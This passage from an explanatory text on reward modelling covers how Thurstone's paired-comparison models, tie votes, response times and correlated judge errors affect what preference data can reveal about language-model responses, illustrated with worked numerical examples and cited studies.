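Moderate transitivity is therefore a test of Case III, just as strong transitivity is a test of Case V. But it is too weak an assumption to replace a model. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that win probabilities can be meaningfully estimated by assuming strong transitivity, but not by assuming moderate transitivity alone.

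A violation of strong transitivity shows that noise is unequal, but the extra noise may belong to a pair of responses rather than to a single one. Xing (2026) gives an example in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and judges find some differences harder to notice than others. At one of the noise levels Xing considers, the best response beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, while the second beats the third 88 per cent of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet Bradley-Terry ranks the second response first. No set of separate dispersions for the three responses could reproduce these votes, because the noise in one comparison could then never exceed the sum of the noise in the other two. Here the noise is 5 units between the best and worst responses, but only 2.5 and 0.5 units in the other two comparisons.

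Xing also looked for unequal noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots after dropping ties. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around any closed loop of pairs should sum to zero. In these votes, 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds did not cancel, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from sampling error, and fewer than 1 in 100 simulated datasets showed as much. So no single set of Bradley-Terry scores explains the votes. The misfit is small, at 0.0034 bits per vote, and may come from pooling different prompts and voters. Counting ties as half wins weakened the result.

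### How many responses does it take?

Estimating how variable each response is requires more data than detecting that the noise is unequal. For n responses, Thurstone counted n means and n dispersions, which reduce to 2n − 2 unknowns when one response's mean is set as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit. If judges compare every pair, they supply n(n − 1)/2 proportions.

| Responses | Unknowns | Proportions |
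|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

At least four responses are needed, because with fewer there are more unknowns than proportions. If every pair of errors has the same unknown correlation, that correlation is one more unknown and the minimum rises to five.

The votes in the example therefore don't determine the three responses' dispersions. The same votes would result if A had a mean of 1.58 and a dispersion of 1, and C had a mean of 2.39 and a dispersion of 4.82. But C has the highest mean in every solution, because in Case III the response that wins a majority always has the higher mean. C's dispersion is also always more than four times that of either rival. Comparisons among three responses can thus be enough to identify the one judged most variably, but not to determine its dispersion.

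Having enough proportions is necessary but not always sufficient. If all the responses have the same mean, votes on every pair split evenly whatever the dispersions are, so adding more responses doesn't help. Small differences in means help only slightly. For a known difference in means, a vote gives the most information about the noise when the better response wins about 94 per cent of the time. At 57 per cent, each vote gives about one thirty-sixth as much. Near-unanimous votes also give little information.

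Thurstone, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), estimated dispersions from real votes. He asked 250 pupils at a Chicago high school which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 78 pairs from a list of 13. They had to choose even if they were guessing. For each group on the list, he converted its vote shares against the other twelve into normal deviates and measured how much those deviates varied. A large dispersion pulls all of a group's vote shares towards 50 per cent, so its deviates vary less. He used this relationship to calculate each group's dispersion as a multiple of the average dispersion. For the English, it works out at 1.31.

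The fitted vote shares missed the real ones by an average of 3.6 percentage points under Case V and 2.5 under Case III. Case III should fit better anyway, since it has 24 adjustable numbers instead of 12. But with 250 votes per pair, sampling error alone would produce an average miss of roughly 2 to 2.5 points, which could account for most or all of Case III's average miss but not Case V's. The largest dispersion was for Jews, and Case V's errors were also largest there. Thurstone concluded that the pupils' attitudes varied more towards Jews than towards any other group on the list, which is the kind of disagreement a dispersion should measure. However, he warned that the errors in his estimates were "undoubtedly large".

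He also proposed a quick check, which is to plot one item's normal deviates against another's, with one point for each item that both were compared with. If the line through the points has a slope close to 1 for most pairs of items, Case V is good enough.

Thurstone's calculation was meant to find differences in dispersion, but it assumed that those differences were fairly small. Burros and Gibson (1954), in *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment*, removed that assumption. Mackay and Chaiy (1982), in *Parameter estimation for the thurstone case III model*, simulated votes with known means and dispersions and tried to recover those values with three estimation criteria. The criteria differed significantly in how well they recovered the values, so the choice of fitting method affects the estimates even when the model is correct.

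### One pair per prompt

Data for training reward models are very different from Thurstone's. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* counts the comparisons in two public datasets after removing ties. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had a single pair of responses. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 did, and only one prompt had comparisons that formed a closed loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A.

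Each pair also gets too few votes. In the example, C beats A 57 per cent of the time, and a developer would need about 230 votes on that pair to be reasonably sure that C wins more than half the time. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair.

A reward model that predicts dispersions must therefore generalise across prompts. Suppose a network learns to recognise funny, cautious, terse and long-winded answers, and each kind is compared with each of the others many times across thousands of prompts. Thurstone's count then applies to the four kinds instead of to four individual responses. This only works if each kind has much the same mean and dispersion from one prompt to the next, or if the network can predict how they change. Funny answers, for example, probably have different means when the prompt asks for a wedding speech and when it asks for a letter of condolence.

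Generalising cannot remove a further limit without extra assumptions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all the means and dispersions by the same positive number leaves every vote share unchanged. In the running example, doubling them all gives C a mean of 3 and a dispersion of 6, and C still beats A 57 per cent of the time.

Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so this multiplier can differ between prompts. Forced choices can show that people judge one poem more variably than another written for the same prompt, but not that they judge poems more variably than answers to an arithmetic question, because no vote connects the two scales. If a trained network predicts such a difference, it must come from how the network generalises or from restrictions the developer imposed.

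*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people for the best of three responses is enough to determine the means, dispersions and correlations, but only once a few conventions fix the scale. With pairs, allowing unrestricted correlations adds many more unknowns. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, a Thurstone model of n items with unrestricted correlations needs n + 2 constraints before the data can determine the remaining parameters.

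### Fixing the unit with known thresholds

A fixed standard of quality can supply the missing unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proposes asking two extra questions about each response, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Each question compares the response's latent utility with its own threshold, which is the same for all responses.

If the thresholds are t1 and t2, and z1 and z2 are the normal deviates of the shares of judges who say yes, then

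dispersion = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2)

mean = t1 + z1 · dispersion

If the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the one for "excellent" is 2, then 69 per cent of judges in the example call C acceptable and 43 per cent call it excellent, so z1 is 0.50 and z2 is −0.17. The dispersion is therefore 2/0.67 = 3 and the mean is 0 + 0.50 · 3 = 1.5, which match the example's values. For A, 97.7 per cent say acceptable and 2.3 per cent say excellent, so the deviates are 2 and −2, which give a dispersion of 0.5 and a mean of 1. The calculation for each response uses only that response's two percentages and no comparisons.

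One threshold would not be enough, because a 69 per cent pass rate fits any mean that is half the dispersion. The "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena provides roughly one such threshold. Two thresholds that are close together are little better than one, and if they are extreme, nearly everybody gives the same answer. Only about 3 judges in 100,000 would call B excellent, so these two thresholds would be useless in practice for measuring B's dispersion.

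In a simulation with known dispersions between 0.01 and 3, one model received both votes and threshold labels, and another received only votes. The model with both recovered the means and dispersions better, even when up to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong.

In the experiments on real data, an existing reward model or a language-model judge scored each response in place of people, and the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels with two cut-off points. A single machine score contains no information about how much people differ, so the dispersion learned from these labels may partly measure the network's error in predicting the scores.

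*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* applies a similar idea to differences between responses. It uses the noise scale s for each prompt and a known margin c, in reward units, for each comparison. The model's score for the comparison is (d − c)/s, which is the log-odds that a judge perceives a lead greater than c.

These scores determine s unless there is a way to give each response a number so that every margin is the difference between the two responses' numbers. If such numbers exist, a change in the rewards can offset a change in s, leaving the scores the same.

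Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than that of a third response, D, so A's is 3 higher than D's. Let s be 2. With a margin of 1 on every comparison, the scores for A over B, B over D and A over D are 0.5, 0 and 1. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards, since 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, but leaves a margin of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The total is therefore −1/s, and since it equals 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, s must be 2. If the margins were 1, 1 and 2, they would cancel too, and the scores would not determine s.

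A single pair is enough if we know how often judges see a lead larger than each of two margins. With margins of 0 and 2, the difference between the two log-odds is 2/s, which gives us s.

This theorem has little direct use with current datasets. No prompt in HelpSteer2 satisfies the condition, and only 12 in HelpSteer3 do, excluding one comparison of a response with itself in each dataset. Annotators also report a category such as "much better", which does not directly give the log-odds. The researchers therefore fit one network on all prompts to predict s from the prompt, and do not claim that its output equals the judges' noise. They show that the two can differ by constructing a case in which two prompts get different scales only because the lengths of their responses vary by different amounts.

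Stated strengths of preference have a similar ambiguity. In HelpSteer3, when the other annotators all favoured the same response, a held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4 per cent of the time if their average preference was weak and every time if it was strong. Strong preferences are clearly more reproducible, but the data don't show whether this is because the gap between the responses is larger or because the noise in the judgements is smaller.

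### What a tie button adds

The tie button introduces a threshold without any extra questions. Take Rao and Kupper's rule for ties, with normal errors and with the indifference threshold now written τ, and let s be the dispersion of the comparison, √(σ1² + σ2²). If zA and zB are the normal deviates of the shares voting for A and for B, then

zA = (d − τ)/s

zB = (−d − τ)/s

Adding the two equations removes d, and subtracting them removes τ:

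s = −2τ / (zA + zB)

d = s · (zA − zB) / 2

So the three vote shares on one pair determine both the gap and the dispersion, in units of τ. For example, shares of 60 per cent for A, 30 per cent for ties and 10 per cent for B imply a gap of 1.5τ and a dispersion of 1.9τ.

Recording ties helps most on evenly matched pairs, where forced choice is least informative. Suppose 40 per cent of judges prefer A, 20 per cent declare a tie and 40 per cent prefer B. The normal deviate for each 40 per cent share is −0.25, so the gap is zero and the dispersion is 3.9τ. On another pair the shares are 10, 80 and 10 per cent. The gap is again zero, but the deviates are −1.28 and the dispersion is 0.8τ. The judges perceive large differences in the first pair and hardly any in the second, but forced choices would split fifty-fifty on both.

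A few votes are enough to distinguish these two pairs. With five judges per pair, guessing "high dispersion" if at most two declare a tie, and "low dispersion" otherwise, would be right 94 per cent of the time for either pair.

One pair shows only the combined dispersion, not which response it comes from. Three responses are enough to separate their individual dispersions. Suppose τ is 0.5 in the original example.

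| Pair | First wins (%) | Tie (%) | Second wins (%) | Dispersion of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 76.0 | 22.3 | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| C and B | 62.9 | 11.6 | 25.5 | 3.04 |
| C and A | 50.0 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 3.04 |

The squared dispersion of each comparison is the sum of the squared dispersions of its two responses. Adding the squares for the two pairs that contain C, subtracting the square for A and B, and halving the result gives 9, so C's dispersion is 3. The same calculation gives 0.5 for each of A and B. Ties thus reduce the minimum number of responses needed from four to three, and the method works even when all the means are equal.

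If judges also use the same τ for every prompt, ties make the scales of different prompts comparable, which forced choices could not do. A developer could then say that people judge the poems more variably than the arithmetic.

### When ties mislead

All of this depends on a common threshold. The vote shares fix only the ratio of s to τ, so a low tie rate can mean either that judges perceive large differences or that they are willing to report small ones. If the dispersion is 1 for both even pairs above, a threshold of 0.25 produces the 40/20/40 vote and one of 1.28 produces the 10/80/10 vote. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* makes the general point that thresholds that vary freely between prompts can absorb any change in the noise scale.

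The threshold might also increase with the noise. A judge who knows that poems are hard to assess may require a larger difference before stating a preference between two of them. If τ is always the same multiple of s, evenly matched pairs have the same tie rate whatever their dispersion, so ties provide no information about dispersion.

Evidence that thresholds vary is hard to interpret for the same reason. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold vary between pairs of chatbots, but letting the dispersion vary instead might have fixed some of the same errors.

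Careless judges make responses look more variable than they are. Suppose attentive judges would choose A 10% of the time, declare a tie 80% of the time and choose B 10% of the time. If half the judges instead click "A" or "B" at random without reading, the split becomes 30/40/30, and the inferred dispersion rises from 0.8τ to 1.9τ. Judges who declare a tie because they are torn have the opposite effect, so the funny eulogy and the moving one could get many ties and appear to have a low dispersion.

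Assuming a bell curve can also distort the estimate, especially for contested outputs. Suppose the political joke that splits judges between 2 and −2 is compared with the plain response, and the threshold is 0.5. Only 6 per cent of judges declare a tie. The formula correctly marks the joke as contested, but it gives a dispersion of 6.6, almost three times the true standard deviation of 2.2.

Correlated errors would also invalidate the inference from pairs to single responses, because the squared dispersions of two responses would no longer add up to that of the pair. If Davidson's model is right, a tie is a separate option with its own error, so the number of ties on an even pair doesn't indicate how variably people judge the two responses.

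A developer can test some of these assumptions. If they hold, then with four or more responses to a prompt, the dispersions inferred from ties should agree with those inferred from wins and losses. Asking the same judges to compare the same pairs again would show how much of the dispersion comes from individual judges changing their answers and how much from consistent disagreement between judges.

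### Response times

The time a judge takes to choose also gives information about the strength of their preference. Psychologists often describe a choice with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches one of two barriers. The stronger the judge's preference, the faster the evidence drifts towards a barrier.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this model to train reward models. If r is the difference in reward and the barriers are at 1 and −1, then

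P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average time = tanh(r) / r

where tanh(r) equals A's share of the votes minus B's. When r is 0, the average time is 1. The first formula is Bradley-Terry with the gap doubled, so ignoring the times leads back to the standard model. Dividing the second formula into the difference in vote shares gives r directly.

Decision times can help distinguish indifference from opposing preferences when the vote is even. If all the judges are indifferent, they take 1 unit of time on average. If half prefer A with strength 2 and half prefer B with strength 2, the vote is still even, but the average time falls to 0.48.

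Sawarni and colleagues assume that all judges share the same rewards, so their formula does not give the average preference of a mixed group. Suppose half the judges value B 3 units above A and the other half value it 1 unit below. The average difference is 1 unit in B's favour, but votes alone imply 0.12, and dividing by the average time gives 0.21.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by weighting each vote by its response time, so that quick votes count much more than slow ones. With barriers at 1 and −1, a choice made after 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3, and one made after 1 unit has a weight of about 0.16. They prove that the average weighted vote equals the group's average preference, however opinions are distributed, even if each anonymous judge votes only once. They can also estimate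 the position of the barriers from the response times. Response times can therefore show which side of a divided group feels more strongly, which can't be determined from votes alone.

The proof assumes that all judges have the same barriers, meaning they are equally cautious. A hasty judge, whose barriers are close together, answers quickly and almost at random, so a group of hasty judges would look like a group with strong, opposing preferences.

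That assumption looks doubtful in an experiment that Xing reanalysed, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', perhaps because they differed in caution, attention or eyesight. Response times were still informative, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time gave about 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, and a single choice gave almost none.

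Choosing between two bars takes much less reading than choosing between two essays. *ResponseRank* (2025) used response times on a dataset of text comparisons and found only a weak signal, even after adjusting for how fast each annotator worked. The paper suggests that simpler tasks, with a forced choice and immediate feedback, might show a stronger link between response time and preference. Developers would first have to record response times, and Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet include them.

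## What if the errors on two responses are correlated?

Case III assumes that a judge's error on one response is unrelated to the error on the other, which is often false. For example, a judge who dislikes bullet points will undervalue both responses if both use them. The correlation r in Thurstone's general law accounts for such shared errors.

The same dislike can also link verdicts on different pairs. If an annotator judges fifty pairs, the dislike may influence a dozen of the verdicts. The dataset then contains fewer independent opinions than votes, so the vote shares are less certain than they look. Correlation within a comparison instead changes the vote share that a given difference in quality produces.

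### Generous moods and contrast

Thurstone gave examples of both positive and negative correlation. A judge in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both handwriting specimens, so the errors rise and fall together and r is positive. But a judge who finds one specimen unusually good may think less of the other by contrast, which makes r negative.

Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey, where nothing else distracts the judge, and weak for complex things such as handwriting and drawings. He set r to zero in Case III for this reason, but presented the idea as a conjecture that still needed an experiment. His argument covers only contrast, which makes the correlation negative. Positive correlation is probably the bigger problem for language models, because two responses sampled from the same model often share a length, format and tone.

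Suppose A's mean utility is 0.3 above B's and both dispersions are 1. The table shows the vote at different correlations and the gap a Bradley-Terry model would learn from that vote.

| Correlation | Noise in the comparison | A wins (%) | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 57 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 58 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 62 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 75 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 98 | 4.06 |

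Contrast makes little difference here, since A would win 56 per cent of the votes even at a correlation of −1. Positive correlation matters far more, because the shared part of the error cancels when the judge compares the two responses. If two essays differ only in one corrected typo, nearly all judges prefer the corrected one, even if they disagree widely about how good the essay is. The model then learns a gap of 4, as large as the gap between a good answer and a terrible one. A large gap between near-duplicates therefore shows that judges agree on the order, but is weak evidence of how much they care about the difference.

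If the dispersions are equal and the correlation is the same for every pair, all comparisons have the same noise, and the model is still Case V with a different unit. Problems arise when the correlation differs from pair to pair.

Suppose three responses each have a dispersion of 1. A and C are two versions of a bulleted answer, with a correlation of 0.9, and B is an unrelated answer in prose. A has a mean of 0.3, and B and C have means of 0. A beats C in 75 per cent of votes and beats B in 58 per cent, while B and C split the votes evenly. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives scores of 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.23 for C. C scores below B, although the average judge values them equally, because half of C's comparisons were against A, a slightly better version of the same answer.

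### One annotator, many pairs

Suppose 20 annotators each judge 50 pairs of a concise and a detailed answer, and the developer wants to know how often people prefer the concise one. There are 1,000 votes, but an annotator who likes brevity will tend to vote for it again and again. If any two votes by the same annotator have a correlation ρ, and each annotator casts m votes, then

effective number of votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

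With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 votes are worth about 170 independent ones. The standard error of a vote share near 50 per cent is 3.8 percentage points, not the 1.6 that the usual formula gives. More votes from the same people hardly help, because votes from 20 annotators with this correlation can never be worth more than 200 independent ones. If 200 annotators cast five votes each, the same 1,000 votes are worth about 710.

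Verdicts can also depend on each other because they involve the same response. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, and A is compared with B and with C. A wins both comparisons a quarter of the time if different judges make them, but a third of the time if one judge makes both and the impression of A persists. This dependence can be useful. When the same judges compare A with C and B with C, each judge's opinion of C affects both verdicts and partly cancels in the difference between the two vote shares, which has a third less variance than it would with separate judges.

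The 2012 review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* pays special attention to dependent comparisons. According to the review, models that allow for dependence are more realistic but numerically hard to fit, because the joint probability of all of one judge's verdicts is an integral over many dimensions. The review therefore explores a shortcut that uses the joint probabilities of only two verdicts at a time. A developer who only needs accurate error bars can more simply resample whole annotators instead of single votes.

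The practical danger is overconfidence in the reward model. A model trained and tested on votes from the same 20 people may predict held-out votes well because it has learned those people's tastes.

### Red buses and blue buses

The effects of correlation are most obvious when people choose among more than two options. The economist Gerard Debreu gave the standard example in 1960, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* retells it. Half of the population prefers red buses to blue ones. Two companies make red buses, and the public is evenly split between them. People are therefore evenly split on every pair of buses, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three equal scores. The logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to several options, then predicts that a third of people will choose each bus when offered all three. That would mean two thirds choose a red bus, although only half of the population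 prefers red.

The cause is Luce's choice axiom, from which Davidson derived his tie model. Economists call it independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because it requires that adding an option not change the odds between the others. Independent Gumbel errors imply this axiom, but the errors on the two red buses are strongly correlated, since a person who likes one likes the other.

With normal errors, equal means and equal dispersions, the blue bus's share of a three-way choice is

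1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2) / 2π

where r is the correlation between the two red buses. The share is a third when r is 0, 45 per cent when r is 0.9 and a half when r is 1. The pairwise votes are fifty-fifty in all three cases.

### When annotators see more than two responses

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF and IIA* that people's preferences about text do not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any response has near-synonyms. If a chatbot has to guess someone's favourite pet, adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" should not take votes from "dog". They found that the problem this causes is "not pronounced" when developers train the reward model on pairs, but becomes severe when annotators pick the best of several responses.

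Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer one kind of answer and 40 per cent prefer another, and each annotator is indifferent between answers of the same kind. If they choose among two answers of the more popular kind and one of the less popular kind, the first two get 30 per cent of the votes each and the third gets 40. A logit model fitted to these votes gives the less popular kind a lead of log(40/30) = 0.29. With one answer of each kind, the same annotators would give the more popular kind a lead of log(60/40) = 0.41.

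Xu and colleagues prove a general version for queries with k responses sampled from the starting model. Let ζ be the share of the popular kind among the samples. With enough data, the reward model prefers the wrong kind whenever the majority is smaller than

(ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ)

This expression is the average share of popular answers in queries that contain both kinds. For pairs it is always a half, so any majority is enough. If the starting model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time and annotators see four responses, a majority of less than 66 per cent loses. A starting model that already suits most people makes the problem worse, because it puts more popular answers in each query and they split the majority's votes.

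They also tested this on a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The only prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer it concisely and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators and was told to favour concise answers 30 per cent of the time and informative ones 70 per cent of the time. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test cases when it was trained on 800 pairs. It did worse than chance, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher, when it was trained on 800 queries with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

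The order reverses because three answers sharing 70 per cent of the votes get about 23 per cent each, less than the 30 per cent for the single concise answer. A majority above 75 per cent would have produced the right order, though with too small a gap. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, but the result follows so directly from the model that human votes of this kind would very likely give the same one.

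Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. It doesn't help in the three-answer example if the conversion only records that the winner beat each of the others. The unpopular answer then beats a given popular one in 40 per cent of choices and loses to it in 30 per cent, which gives the same wrong lead of 0.29. Asking annotators to rank all three would fix this, because the 60 per cent who prefer the popular answers would rank both above the unpopular one.

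Two other training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning treats the logarithm of the policy's own probability for a response as its reward. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea that can be phrased in 10 ways and 40 per cent prefer one that can be phrased in 100. Under this method, each phrasing of the popular idea should be 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the other, so the policy expresses the popular idea only 15/(15 + 100) = 13 per cent of the time. Since long messages can be reworded in more ways than short ones, the method favours long answers. SLiC has the same fault. Ordinary RLHF and DPO avoid it because they multiply the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so the number of phrasings doesn't matter.

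### Why votes on pairs cannot reveal the correlations

A developer who wants to model correlations first has to estimate them. Thurstone saw in 1927 that if every pair may have its own correlation, each new vote share adds an unknown, and the unknowns always outnumber the vote shares. His five cases avoid this problem by restricting the correlations.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* proves this for normal errors. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same votes on every pair, even after fixing the zero point and the unit. The buses are the simplest example, since their votes split fifty-fifty whatever the correlation.

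The estimate still fails when the means are unequal. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise in every comparison has a standard deviation of 1.41. A beats B and B beats C 76 per cent of the time, and A beats C 92 per cent of the time. Now raise B's mean to 1.2. The win rates stay the same if the noise between A and B falls to 1.13 and the noise between B and C rises to 1.70, because each win rate depends only on the difference in means divided by the noise.

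This is consistent with Thurstone's count for Case III, which assumes zero correlations, so the n dispersions alone determine the noise in every comparison. When the correlations are free, each of the n(n − 1)/2 comparisons has its own noise.

| Responses | Vote shares | Unknowns in Case III | Unknowns with free correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
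| 10 | 45 | 18 | 53 |

With free correlations the vote shares always fall n − 2 short of the unknowns, so comparing more responses makes the shortfall larger.

### Choosing the best of three

Asking people to choose the best of three responses supplies the missing information. In the bus example, the blue bus's share determines r when the means and dispersions are equal. About a hundred best-of-three choices would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.9 from zero.

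*Learning Correlated Reward Models* proves the general case for three responses geometrically. The proof starts from the share of people who would give each of the six possible rankings, which can be calculated from the pairwise and best-of-three votes together. For instance, the share who rank A above B and B above C is the share who prefer B to C, minus the share who choose B as the best of three.

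1. Only differences between utilities affect choices, and three utilities have two independent differences. Each judge is therefore a point on a plane, and all the judges form a bell-shaped cloud. Three lines, on which A equals B, B equals C and A equals C, cross at one point and cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking.
2. Stretch the plane until the cloud is round and has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The lines stay straight, but the angles between them change, and those angles now contain the information about the covariance.
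3. The distance from the centre of the cloud to each line is the normal deviate of the vote on that pair. Votes on pairs fix these three distances and nothing else.
4. Take two of the lines and the wedge between them that lies on the far side from the centre. With the distances fixed, the share of judges in that wedge grows steadily as its angle widens. The observed share therefore fixes the angle.
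5. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The three directions must add up in the same way, like the sides of a triangle, so the angles fix the relative noise of the three comparisons. Undoing the stretch gives the means and the covariance.

With more than three responses, each group of three yields an answer in its own unit. If two groups share a pair, the noise in that pair must be the same in both, so their answers can be put in the same unit. A chain of groups linked this way extends that unit to all the responses.

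The number of choices needed grows roughly with n²/ε², where n is the number of responses and ε is the permitted error. Doubling the number of responses or halving the error therefore requires about four times as much data. The paper proves that no method can do much better, because every pair has to appear together in about 1/ε² choices. The guarantee also contains the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Three responses have six possible rankings, so γ is at most one sixth and the factor is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore shows how the data requirement grows but is no use for planning an annotation budget.

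The experiments used simulated choices, ratings of jokes and films, and rankings of sushi. The task was to predict which of two items a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four other items. Correlations should help, because somebody who liked one Spider-Man film will probably like the next. The table shows the median accuracy in per cent for some of the tests.

| Data | Logit | Correlated model, trained on pairs | Correlated model, trained on best of three |
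|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal means, correlated | 50 | 51 | 67 |
| Simulated, unequal means, uncorrelated | 70 | 66 | 70 |
| Simulated, unequal means, correlated | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Netflix films with most ratings | 61 | 56 | 61 |
| Sushi, everyone ranked every kind | 66 | 65 | 68 |

The simulations agree with the theory. When the correlated model was trained on pairs from uncorrelated data, it estimated correlations that did not exist, and on correlated data its estimates could depend on the starting values. On real data, the model trained on three-way choices did better than the one trained on pairs, but it hardly improved on the logit model, which ignores the four ranked items. Across 16 tests, its median accuracy was higher than the logit model's only on the sushi data in the last row, by two points. In most of these datasets, knowing which items are generally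 popular seems to be nearly all that helps.

Correlations matter more when the task is to offer several options. Under the logit model, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which largely appeal to the same people. The model trained on three-way choices gave a menu of sea urchin and ordinary tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna, and more people found their favourite on this menu. Choosing several drafts for a chatbot to show is a similar problem. If it shows only one draft, and the aim is the highest average utility, correlations matter only because ignoring them distorts the estimated means.

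None of these tests involved responses from a language model. In a reward model, each combination of a prompt and a response is a separate item, so a network would have to predict the correlations from the text. The film experiments included a version of this, a linear network that took descriptions of the films as input, and it also did no better than the logit model.

The correlations can also be estimated without best-of-three choices. If one judge compares all three pairs, and their impression of each response persists from one comparison to the next, the verdicts amount to a ranking. The dependence between a judge's votes, which makes standard errors too small, can therefore be used to estimate the correlations, provided the dataset records who cast each vote. A tie button helps too. The impossibility theorem applies to forced choices, whereas if ties are allowed and all pairs share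 the same indifference threshold, the votes on one pair determine its noise. For example, with equal means, standard deviations of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, judges would tie on 28 per cent of uncorrelated pairs and 74 per cent of pairs with a correlation of 0.9.

### Correlation or dispersion?

Even unlimited data on three-way choices cannot show whether two responses have correlated errors or the third response's error is unusually variable. In the earlier example, the errors on the two bulleted answers, A and C, have a correlation of 0.9, and A, C and the prose answer B all have dispersions of 1. If instead no errors were correlated, A and C had dispersions of 0.32, and B had a dispersion of 1.38, the noise would still be 0.45 between A and C and 1.41 in the other two comparisons. People would therefore choose each answer with the same probability as before, whether they were choosing from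 a pair or from all three.

Ameli and colleagues describe the general form of this freedom. Each response i can be given any number v(i), and v(i) + v(j) can then be added to the covariance of every pair of responses i and j, including i = j. The variance of the difference between two responses is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so the added terms cancel. The n + 2 constraints in the 2012 review match this count: one for the zero point, one for the unit and n for the numbers v(i). *Learning Correlated Reward Models* gets a unique answer by requiring each judge's utilities to add up to zero, which is a convention rather than a finding about the judges.

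Both descriptions give the same means, so a developer can use either to rank the responses, but finding contested outputs requires the correct one. Case III would imply that people's judgments of B vary more than four times as much as their judgments of A, when in the original example judgments of all three responses vary equally and A and C merely resemble each other. With four or more responses, Case III can fail to fit the votes, which would expose some of these mistakes. Asking judges whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent would show which description is correct.

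### A covariance model for chatbots

The same study of 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes that introduced factored ties also modelled correlations between chatbots. An unrestricted covariance matrix for 129 chatbots has 8,385 entries, so Ameli and colleagues built it from fewer numbers:

Σ = D + ΛΛᵀ

D contains a separate variance for each chatbot. Λ contains each chatbot's loadings on k shared factors, which might correspond to things like verbosity or skill at coding, although the model doesn't label them. With k = 3 there are 516 numbers to estimate. The noise variance between chatbots i and j is then

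s(i, j) = D(i) + D(j) + |λ(i) − λ(j)|²

where λ(i) is chatbot i's row of loadings. Two chatbots with the same loadings have only their separate variances between them. The researchers divide each difference in mean scores by √s(i, j) to get a standardised gap, z, and put it into the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula in place of the ordinary gap.

Many covariance matrices fit the data equally well, so a correlation of 0.6 between two chatbots means nothing on its own. Ameli and colleagues therefore interpret the variances s(i, j), which are the same for all those matrices. These variances behave like squared distances, so the chatbots can be placed on a map.

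The researchers call these variances identifiable, but that depends on the factor structure. Votes determine only z, and the theorem on pairs shows that z alone cannot separate the means from the noise if the covariance is unrestricted. Ties don't help here because the model's tie threshold is in units of each pair's own noise. With few factors and 3,455 pairs of chatbots, there are far more vote shares than unknowns, so the distances may well be determined, but only if three factors correctly describe how the errors are related.

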